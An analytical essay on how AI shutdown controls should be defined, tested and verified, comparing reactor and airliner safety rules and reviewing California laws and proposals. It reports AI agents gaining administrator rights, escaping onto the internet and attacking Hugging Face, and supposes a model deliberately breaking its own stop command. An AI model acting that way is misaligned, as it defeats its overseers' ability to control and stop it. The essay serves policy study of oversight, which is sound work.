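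The AI Kill Switch Act would probably cause this developer little trouble. The developer can end user access and suspend single accounts at the gateway. It can't stop inference in region D through the scheduler, but it can have the power cut, and the bill sets no time limit. The bill also doesn't require the ability to revoke agents' credentials. If the Secretary of Homeland Security still decided that the broken command was a violation, the developer would have 30 days from discovery to fix it. The U.S. House text requires the Secretary to reissue the shutdown rule every year, so a later version of the rule might include time limits.

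| Test | Customer cut-off | Complete stop |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear functional test | Operable but degraded | Inoperable |
| Single-failure test | Fails, because two paths share a login service | Fails, because it needs every path |
| Probability of failure, with a target of 1 in 100 | Passes, at about 1 in 170 | Fails now, and would fail on about 1 in 20 after repairs |
| Allowed outage time | Continue for a limited time, such as 72 hours | Pause the agents or restore the function another way |
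| AI Kill Switch Act | Complies | Probably complies; otherwise 30 days to repair |

### Why the verdicts differ

For the customer cut-off, the single-failure and probabilistic tests disagree because the shared login service could fail but rarely does. A developer that looked only at the probabilistic target might never fix the shared login. Yet when everything else works, login outages cause more than four-fifths of the expected failures, and separate login services would reduce the total chance of failure from 1 in 830 to about 1 in 4,000. While region D's command is broken, separate logins would make no difference because the gateway has no complete backup, so the developer should repair the command first.

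The functional test and the bill give different results for the complete stop, mainly because of time. A 90-minute power cut that also takes down other services may count as a "technical capability", but it misses a 30-minute limit and causes collateral harm. The 30-day clause adds to the difference by excusing a control that everyone agrees is broken.

In three of the five rows, the verdict also depends on which job the developer has to do, so two engineers could apply the same test correctly and still disagree because one was thinking of customers and the other of agents. As in process plants, the functional test is more useful for deciding what to do today, while the probabilistic test shows that the complete stop was never good enough.

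### Where the comparison with reactors and plants is weak

A reactor's shutdown system may stay much the same for years, while AI companies can change their software every week. But software is much easier to test than a gas valve. After every update, the developer could start a spare copy in each region and stop it with the real command. With weekly tests, a fault like region D's would stay hidden for only three or four days on average.

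But frequent tests of the command don't catch every change. Carlucci and colleagues studied a generic AI company whose agents write code, using methods that trace how accidents arise from interactions between people and equipment. They found that ordinary variations in daily work can gradually make the safeguards less independent. For example, an engineer might move the network controls to the shared login service for convenience. Every path would still pass its own test, but one outage could disable three of them. The developer therefore needs to recheck what each path depends on, as well as whether it works.

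Unknown failure rates are a harder problem. Carlucci and colleagues decided against a numerical risk model because no established method breaks loss of control into measurable steps, no catastrophic case has ever occurred, and tests of what models are inclined to do are still immature. These are strong reasons not to calculate how often an emergency will happen, but weaker reasons not to measure how often a stop command fails, since staff can issue the command as often as they like.

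The measurement would still be rough, because one test a day in each of four regions gives only 28 tests between weekly updates. Supporting a figure of 1 in 100 would take roughly 300 successes, or about 11 a day in each region. An automatic command could be tested that often, but people revoking credentials by hand could not, so the developer would have to use a simpler time-and-success test for them.

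Neither approach accounts for the possibility that an attacker, or the model itself, could cause the fault on purpose at the worst moment. The probabilities above would then be of little use. Marlin, a commentator quoted by Computer Weekly, adds that a shutdown button is itself a target, since someone could steal it, hold it for ransom or fake an order.

The nuclear rule on consequential failures counts equipment as inoperable if the accident itself would disable it. Suppose the specification assumed that agents might gain administrator rights over the login service, as OpenAI's agents gained such rights elsewhere in July. The customer cut-off would then count as inoperable too, even though nothing new had broken. The engineers would have to decide which attacks the control must survive, but they wouldn't need to estimate how likely those attacks were.

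The obvious remedy is to put the controls where the agent can't reach them. Singapore AISI's *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), which had more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, recommends shutdown mechanisms that operate outside the agent's own reasoning, as privileges of the surrounding system. Perez would also have the system verify who sent a stop command and whether they had the authority to send it. But every identity check is another support system that can fail. An emergency account with its own physical key, kept apart from the normal login service, would help to verify the sender and to keep the stop command available if that service fails.

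Stopping an AI system may also harm people who depend on it, such as patients of a hospital that uses the model to sort urgent cases. Reactors pose a similar problem, because a sudden shutdown takes power from the grid, but grid operators plan for the loss of a large plant. An AI developer may not know which of its customers run essential services. Perez proposes requiring hospitals, banks and utilities to maintain a defined minimum service during an AI interruption, such as authorising payments or keeping water running. This is better than weakening the shutdown control, because the fallback would also help if the model failed by accident.

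He also suggests a delay before certain actions become irreversible. In the invented example, a one-hour hold on every payment by an agent would let staff cancel any payment ordered during the 40 minutes of manual revocation, so a longer time limit might be safe for payments. The hold wouldn't help with other damage, such as an agent copying confidential files.

### Published proposals for measurable requirements

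Few published proposals set numerical requirements for AI shutdown. Of the 40 instruments that Perez surveyed, only seven contain a binding requirement to stop anything, and only three of those apply to a system in operation. One of the few precise limits is in California, where a provider has 96 hours to revoke the licence of a customer who has disabled the labelling of AI-generated content, but the system keeps running for everyone else.

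Perez's own proposals concern duties more than measurements. He would require every company needed to stop a system to maintain its part of that capability and to agree on an interruption plan before deployment. His evidence comes from 1,213 incidents of AI harm, which two language models classified. In about 80 percent of them, nothing stopped the system. When an AI agent could have been stopped but wasn't, the technical means were usually missing rather than the legal authority. This supports testing the equipment as well as assigning powers, but the finding depends on how the two models interpreted the reports.

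Guidance from standards bodies is equally general. Perez reports that guidance from the US standards agency NIST calls for mechanisms to deactivate AI systems to be "in place and applied", and that the international standard ISO/IEC 42001 suggests having a plan for returning to an earlier version. Carlucci and colleagues say that general-purpose AI has no established risk-management standard.

The Singapore AISI document comes closer to a design by recommending that operators be able to slow, pause, isolate or terminate an agent, and reverse its effects where necessary. Its section on interruptibility sets no response time, drill schedule or reliability target, and it leaves whoever deploys the agent to set the threshold for intervening.

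*Beyond Training* (2026) counts a platform as having an off-switch if it has documented procedures for limiting access, suspending a customer, retiring a model version and terminating the whole platform. It finds that four vendors partly meet this definition. The invented developer could document all four procedures even if its stop command failed every time in region D.

Carlucci and colleagues come closer to an operating rule. One set of their safety constraints requires a developer that has lost the ability to shut an AI down to restore that ability before the AI continues. This resembles the nuclear response to losing a whole safety function, and it would pause the 400 agents in the example. The condition is clear, but someone would still have to decide when the ability counts as lost.

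Among developers, OpenAI has published the most definite figure: its staff have 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm before pausing the work. This limits how long people may deliberate, but not how long the stop itself may take. RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* reports that there are no clear thresholds for when a loss-of-control incident should trigger an emergency response, a gap that OpenAI's limit does address. The Next Web (2026) reports that the company ultimately wants severe problems to trigger a shutdown without human involvement.

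California may go further. Random Lengths News' *Newsom Orders AI Oversight, Advances AI “Kill Switch”* (2026) describes an order from Governor Gavin Newsom that asks experts to consider a kill switch whose efficacy an independent organisation would continually verify. The order doesn't require a switch, and the experts had until 16 November to recommend changes to the law, according to CBS News' *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation* (2026). Verifying efficacy would require a measure, such as the share of copies stopped within a time limit.

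A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use, and it could bring such measures together. Perez wants outside evaluators to have an enforceable right to inspect safety cases, but he doesn't specify what one for shutdown should contain. The invented developer might claim in its safety case that staff can stop every copy and revoke every credential within 30 minutes, even with the login service down. The evidence would include a map of what each path depends on and timed drills in each region, which would show why the claim is currently false.

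An older and simpler requirement would expose the same faults. Microsoft's 2022 internal standard, as Perez describes it, requires developers to state how long it takes to turn a feature off everywhere it runs. The invented developer would have to write "40 minutes" for its agents' credentials and would have no figure for the scheduler in region D. But the standard requires only a description, so a developer could give the intended time instead of a measured one.

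## Who should set the standard, and who should apply it?

The invented developer takes 40 minutes to revoke credentials, which is over the 30-minute limit. If it could set its own limit, it could choose 60 minutes and pass without repairing anything.

Dealing with a partly broken control involves four jobs: defining what counts as a working control, judging whether a particular fault matters under that definition, checking that judgment, and exercising the power to order a stop. The jobs require different knowledge and bring different pressures, so a good candidate for one may be a bad candidate for another.

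### How reactors and airliners divide the jobs

| Job | Reactor | Airliner | AI developer in California today |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write the definition | The owner proposes it and the NRC approves it in the licence | The FAA sets a master list, and approves each airline's own list | The developer, in its own safety framework |
| Judge a fault | The plant's senior operator | The airline's mechanics and the captain | The developer |
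| Check the judgment | NRC inspectors | FAA inspectors | Nobody has to |
| Order a stop | The licence's deadlines, or the NRC | The list, the captain or the FAA | The developer |

Neither a reactor's owner nor an inspector can change the definition of "operable" in the plant's licence, though the owner can ask the NRC to change it. The wording varies slightly between plants, and under the NRC's manual the version in a plant's licence prevails. If that version conflicts with the agency's guidance, the inspector takes the problem to regional managers.

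The senior operator judges a fault first because they are on shift when it appears. An inspector needs new evidence to challenge that decision. The NRC rarely needs to order a shutdown, because the licence already sets a deadline once the operator declares equipment inoperable.

An airline captain can refuse an aircraft that the minimum equipment list allows to fly, but can't accept one that the list forbids. The person closest to the equipment can therefore be more cautious than the rule requires, but not less.

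The FAA writes the standards for new aircraft designs, but it lets some of the manufacturer's employees decide on the agency's behalf whether parts of a design meet them. This is probably the nearest precedent for letting AI developers apply a public standard to themselves.

### What developers know and what they stand to lose

Nobody outside OpenAI could have found the last running copy of its research model in July. An outsider unfamiliar with the company's schedulers might well write a standard that covered the public gateway but omitted the internal copies. Developers also update their software every week, while a government rule can take months to write. Someone must also be available at any hour to decide how to respond to a fault.

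These are good reasons for letting the developer judge faults first, but weaker reasons for letting it write the definition, because a requirement such as "every copy stops within 30 minutes" can stay the same when the software changes.

The main objection is that a developer pays for a pause, while much of the harm from a failed shutdown may fall on others, as it did on Hugging Face. Developers can reply that an escaped model hurts them too. For example, California's attorney general sued OpenAI in November over cyberattacks by its agents, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. But nuclear plant owners also have a lot to lose from an accident, and that didn't prevent the safety failures at Davis-Besse.

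In November 2001, NRC staff drafted an order that would have shut Davis-Besse down by the end of the year so that workers could inspect the reactor lid. The owner, FirstEnergy, argued that the plant could safely run until a refuelling outage at the end of March. The two sides compromised on a shutdown date of 16 February.

In March, workers repairing a cracked nozzle found that leaking boric acid had eaten through more than six inches of steel. Only a stainless-steel lining less than half an inch thick still held in the reactor's cooling water there. In a 2006 agreement with the US Justice Department, the company's nuclear subsidiary accepted that employees had knowingly given the NRC false information while arguing for the later date, and it agreed to pay $28 million.

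The NRC relied heavily on the owner's account of the lid's condition, and this was probably a more serious failure than the delay. The acid had been corroding the lid for years, and an inspection at the original deadline would have found the damage only about seven weeks sooner. A regulator would be in the same position as the NRC if it received only the developer's description of a shutdown control.

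The Boeing 737 MAX is a better test of delegation. The aircraft had two angle-of-attack sensors, which measure the wing's angle to the oncoming air, but its flight-control software could push the nose down on a signal from just one of them, in effect a 1-out-of-1 arrangement. False readings triggered the software on two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019, and the crashes killed 346 people.

The *Joint Authorities Technical Review* (2019), by experts from the FAA, NASA and foreign regulators, found that the FAA had received information about the software in fragments and so hadn't understood the software well enough to assess it independently. The review also found signs of undue pressure on the Boeing employees who acted for the FAA. The House transportation committee's final report (2020) cites a 2016 Boeing survey in which 39 percent of respondents in this role perceived such pressure.

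The committee found that Boeing learned in 2017 that a cockpit alert, meant to warn pilots when the two sensors disagreed, didn't work on most 737 MAX aircraft. The company decided that this wasn't a safety problem and planned to fix it in 2020. Boeing may have been right that pilots could fly safely without the alert. But it was judging its own product, and the FAA couldn't check that judgment because Boeing didn't tell it about the fault until after the first crash.

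Some inquiries blamed delegation, but a committee appointed by the US Department of Transportation reported in January 2020 that the system was sound. It warned against radical changes, partly because delegation gave the FAA access to expertise it didn't have. Later that year, Congress kept delegation but gave the FAA a say in which company employees could act for it, and made it illegal for their managers to interfere.

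That compromise would suit AI shutdown quite well. A named engineer at the developer could judge each fault and report it directly to a regulator, with legal protection from managers who wanted a different answer. This would draw on the developer's knowledge and keep decisions fast, but it works only if a regulator exists that can understand the report.

### Whether regulators can keep up

A regulator has no product to sell, and it can hold every company to the same time limit. It can also represent outsiders, who have no say in the developer's decisions. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Building Trust in AI Is Critical to the Frontier’s Future*, Vinh Nguyen, a former chief AI officer at the National Security Agency, accepts that voluntary commitments are a start but argues that security and safety will also require enforceable standards and independent oversight.

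Regulators may not have the staff or money for this. *Kako bosta velesili krotili umetno inteligenco*, an article in the Slovenian newspaper Delo, compares the main AI testing agencies in the United States and Britain. The American agency has $15 million a year and the British one almost $90 million, although American developers released 59 notable models last year and British developers only one. If the American agency spent its whole budget on testing those 59 models, it would have about $250,000 for each.

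China has a different version of the problem, with authority and expertise in separate institutions. According to Delo, some of its agencies lack technical capacity, while many of the best experts work at private research institutes that can't demand access to companies' most advanced models.

A small budget limits an agency much less in writing a definition than in testing systems against it. An agency can require that all copies stop within a set time and that unfinished payments go on hold without understanding a company's scheduler. But it needs enough expertise to notice what a definition leaves out, such as agents' credentials.

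Expertise alone wouldn't make a regulator firm. The NRC had specialists, legal authority and a drafted order at Davis-Besse, and it still agreed to a later date. An AI regulator would probably face more pressure to give way, because pausing a widely used model could disrupt millions of customers. A definition written in advance would also help here, because the regulator would have to explain publicly why it was making an exception.

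Some developers favour a body between government and industry. Rubio-Licht (2026), in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*, reports that leaders from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing an industry standards body to test advanced models before deployment. The talks grew out of a July essay in which Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a US-led body similar to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, a private organisation that writes and enforces rules for American stockbrokers.

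The brokers' organisation can pay for expertise because the industry funds it. But a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, oversees the organisation and has to approve most of its rules. An AI body without similar supervision would let developers write their own standard together instead of separately. This would make the standard more uniform but wouldn't remove the conflict of interest.

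Developers seem more open to outside testing than they were two years ago. Several of the largest fiercely opposed SB 1047, the 2024 California bill that combined a shutdown duty with outside audits, according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). Rubio-Licht reports that OpenAI is now backing the federal FRONTIER Act. As introduced, the act would have auditors check each developer against its own framework, so a company can support this kind of outside checking and still want to write the definition itself.

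### What independent verifiers add

An independent verifier could have more technical skill than a small agency and a smaller stake in the product than the developer. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, did such work in October 2026 when it reviewed part of Anthropic's risk report. Anthropic had concluded that, as of July, its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm through misalignment, the pursuit of aims their developer didn't intend.

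METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mostly because the models weren't yet capable enough to do such harm, and less because of the company's safeguards and training. METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and wasn't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

The reason for a favourable verdict matters because it might no longer hold for a more capable model, just as a harder demand might have changed the outcome at Browns Ferry. An AI company that had only its own conclusion of "low risk" might not realise how soon it needed to repeat the assessment.

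METR also saw examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, and these made METR think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. So a verifier can learn things that the public can't if the developer gives it access. The case also shows that a verifier can publicly criticise a company whose cooperation it needs, but not how often verifiers do so. METR was also reviewing a written argument, not watching staff stop a model.

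According to CalMatters, METR staff member Rif Saurous told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with AI companies so that the companies will keep working with them. Rules about fees don't fully remove this pressure, because an auditor paid the same whatever it finds can still lose the next contract or its access to the next model.

Letting developers choose their auditor adds to the problem even if every auditor is honest. Suppose five auditors use different methods, and each independently has a 70 percent chance of rejecting a borderline shutdown control. An auditor picked at random would pass the control 30 percent of the time. But the chance that at least one of the five would pass it is about 83 percent, and a developer that knew their methods could hire that one.

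The California Chamber of Commerce raised a related objection when legislators considered a bill to register AI auditors. According to a hearing summary by Citizen Portal, the Chamber's representative called the bill premature because the field lacked objective standards and ways to judge auditors' quality. She warned that a registry without clear standards would encourage inconsistent audits and "breed distrust". A supporter of the bill compared AI audits to audited financial statements, which businesses depend on.

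The Chamber was right that an audit means little without a standard. Financial auditors, for example, check companies against accounting rules that others have written. This is a reason to write the standard first, but auditors are still needed. A useful standard for shutdown could be fairly short. Two competent verifiers would probably disagree much less about how long it took to stop every copy of a model than about whether the model was "safe".

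### California's answer changed between September and November

Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws on AI auditing on 9 September 2026. *SB 813* (GovBuddy, 2026) gives the state's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to develop criteria and procedures for designating independent verification organisations. The agency must consider whether an applicant has enough technical expertise and is free from control by the companies it assesses. Those companies may pay a verifier at market rates, but the payment can't depend on the result.

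SB 813 doesn't require any developer to hire a verifier. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, an audit done to a standard identified under the law is relevant evidence but doesn't settle the case. That gives developers some reason to get an audit voluntarily.

The law also leaves much of the definition to the verifiers. Each applicant proposes the benchmarks, metrics and methods it would use. The agency must hold working groups on standards that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies, but the law sets no pass mark for an AI system. One verifier could therefore test only whether customers lose access, while another tested whether every copy stops. The invented developer would pass the first test and fail the second.

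The other law creates a public registry of AI auditors by 1 January 2029, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). From then on, only registered auditors may sell or conduct audits of whether a company's internal controls comply with state law. People can report an auditor's misconduct to the agency, which can investigate and remove the auditor from the registry.

Registered auditors can't seek or accept a job with a company while they are auditing it. An earlier draft also had a 12-month ban on working for a company after auditing it and on auditing a recent employer. The final version replaced this with a general ban on auditing when a relationship would be likely to impair independence. An auditor could apparently finish an audit in March and start negotiating for a job with the same company in April, and that prospect is the sort of soft pressure Saurous described.

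Nine days after signing the laws, Newsom issued Executive Order N-9-26 to speed up both and have experts recommend further changes. One proposal under consideration was to place a verifier inside each leading AI company to carry out regular audits, according to TheWrap's *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Signs Executive Order to Rein in AI*. Another was to verify companies' safety frameworks against standards that a verifier considered adequate. Verifiers would then have had a large part in writing the definition as well as checking compliance with it.

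An on-site verifier could see a fault much sooner than one that visits once a year. The NRC already keeps its own inspectors at each plant and limits how long they stay so that they don't become too close to the owner. But Davis-Besse had resident inspectors who didn't discover the hole in the lid, so being on site helps only if someone examines the right equipment.

The experts' report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, came out on 18 November. According to Random Lengths News, its main proposal is for the state to set baseline standards that all AI companies must follow. Companies would have to undergo independent testing and verification throughout training, development and deployment, and have verified procedures for shutting their models down.

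The panel's other recommendations would give the state more control over the verifiers, according to CalMatters. The state would license them and could revoke a licence if a verifier lost its independence or expertise. The panel also suggests that the state consider assigning evaluations itself, so that companies no longer choose who tests them. This would address the problem of five verifiers and one lenient method. It wouldn't remove all the pressure over access, because a developer could still be slow to share information with a critic unless the law required cooperation.

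Large developers would have to demonstrate that they can shut their models down in an emergency. This requires more than describing a procedure, but how much more depends on what counts as a demonstration. Cutting off customers once, on a date the company chose, wouldn't show that staff could stop every internal copy on another day. A useful state standard would say which shutdown paths developers must test separately and how often they must repeat the tests.

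The panel also wants companies to report more kinds of incident, and to report critical ones within 48 hours instead of 15 days. That would help officials respond to an emergency. But they might still not learn about a broken shutdown control that nobody had yet needed, so the standard would have to require reports of those faults as well.

These are all still recommendations. State legislators can introduce new bills from 7 December, and Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to work with them on incident reporting and "real shutdown authority". Anthropic's chief global affairs officer, Tino Cuéllar, said the company was encouraged that the report advanced the discussion of independent evaluation.

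### Who may order a stop, and who may end it

The panel would also let the state order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. CalMatters says this power would apply when a company refuses to contain a system that has gone wrong. The developer would therefore remain responsible for the first response.

That seems the right order, because governments are usually too slow to act first. The FAA grounded the 737 MAX three days after the second crash, after China and the European Union had already done so. The agents that attacked Hugging Face spread through its systems in hours. A government order is more useful for stopping an unwilling company than for stopping a fast-moving model.

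Frazier and Klaassen (2026) warn in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, written for the legal publication Lawfare, that proposals for AI kill switches leave it dangerously unclear who would use the switch, what it would shut off and when using it would be justified.

California's panel at least partly answers the first of these questions by naming the state and saying when it would step in. What the switch shuts off depends on how "shutdown" is defined. A developer told only to "shut down the model" could cut off only its customers' access and claim to have obeyed, but an order based on a written standard could explicitly require a complete stop.

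It is harder to specify in advance when a stop is justified. By Anthropic's account, the government issued its June order on too little evidence. Officials made the opposite error at Davis-Besse, where they had good reason to inspect but waited. Requiring full proof before any stop would make such delays more common, but requiring no proof would make unjustified stops more likely. A reasonable compromise is to allow a short emergency order on limited evidence but require written findings to extend it, much as the FRONTIER Act would.

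Someone also has to decide when a stopped system may restart. Offshore operators need the regulator's approval to resume work after repairing a blowout preventer. OpenAI made that decision alone when it resumed testing in July, and its agents were back on the internet within a day.

An outside check before restarting the tests would have delayed OpenAI's research somewhat, but the tests were already stopped and no customer depended on them. The case for such a check is weaker when a hospital or bank relies on the model, because a long wait could itself cause harm.
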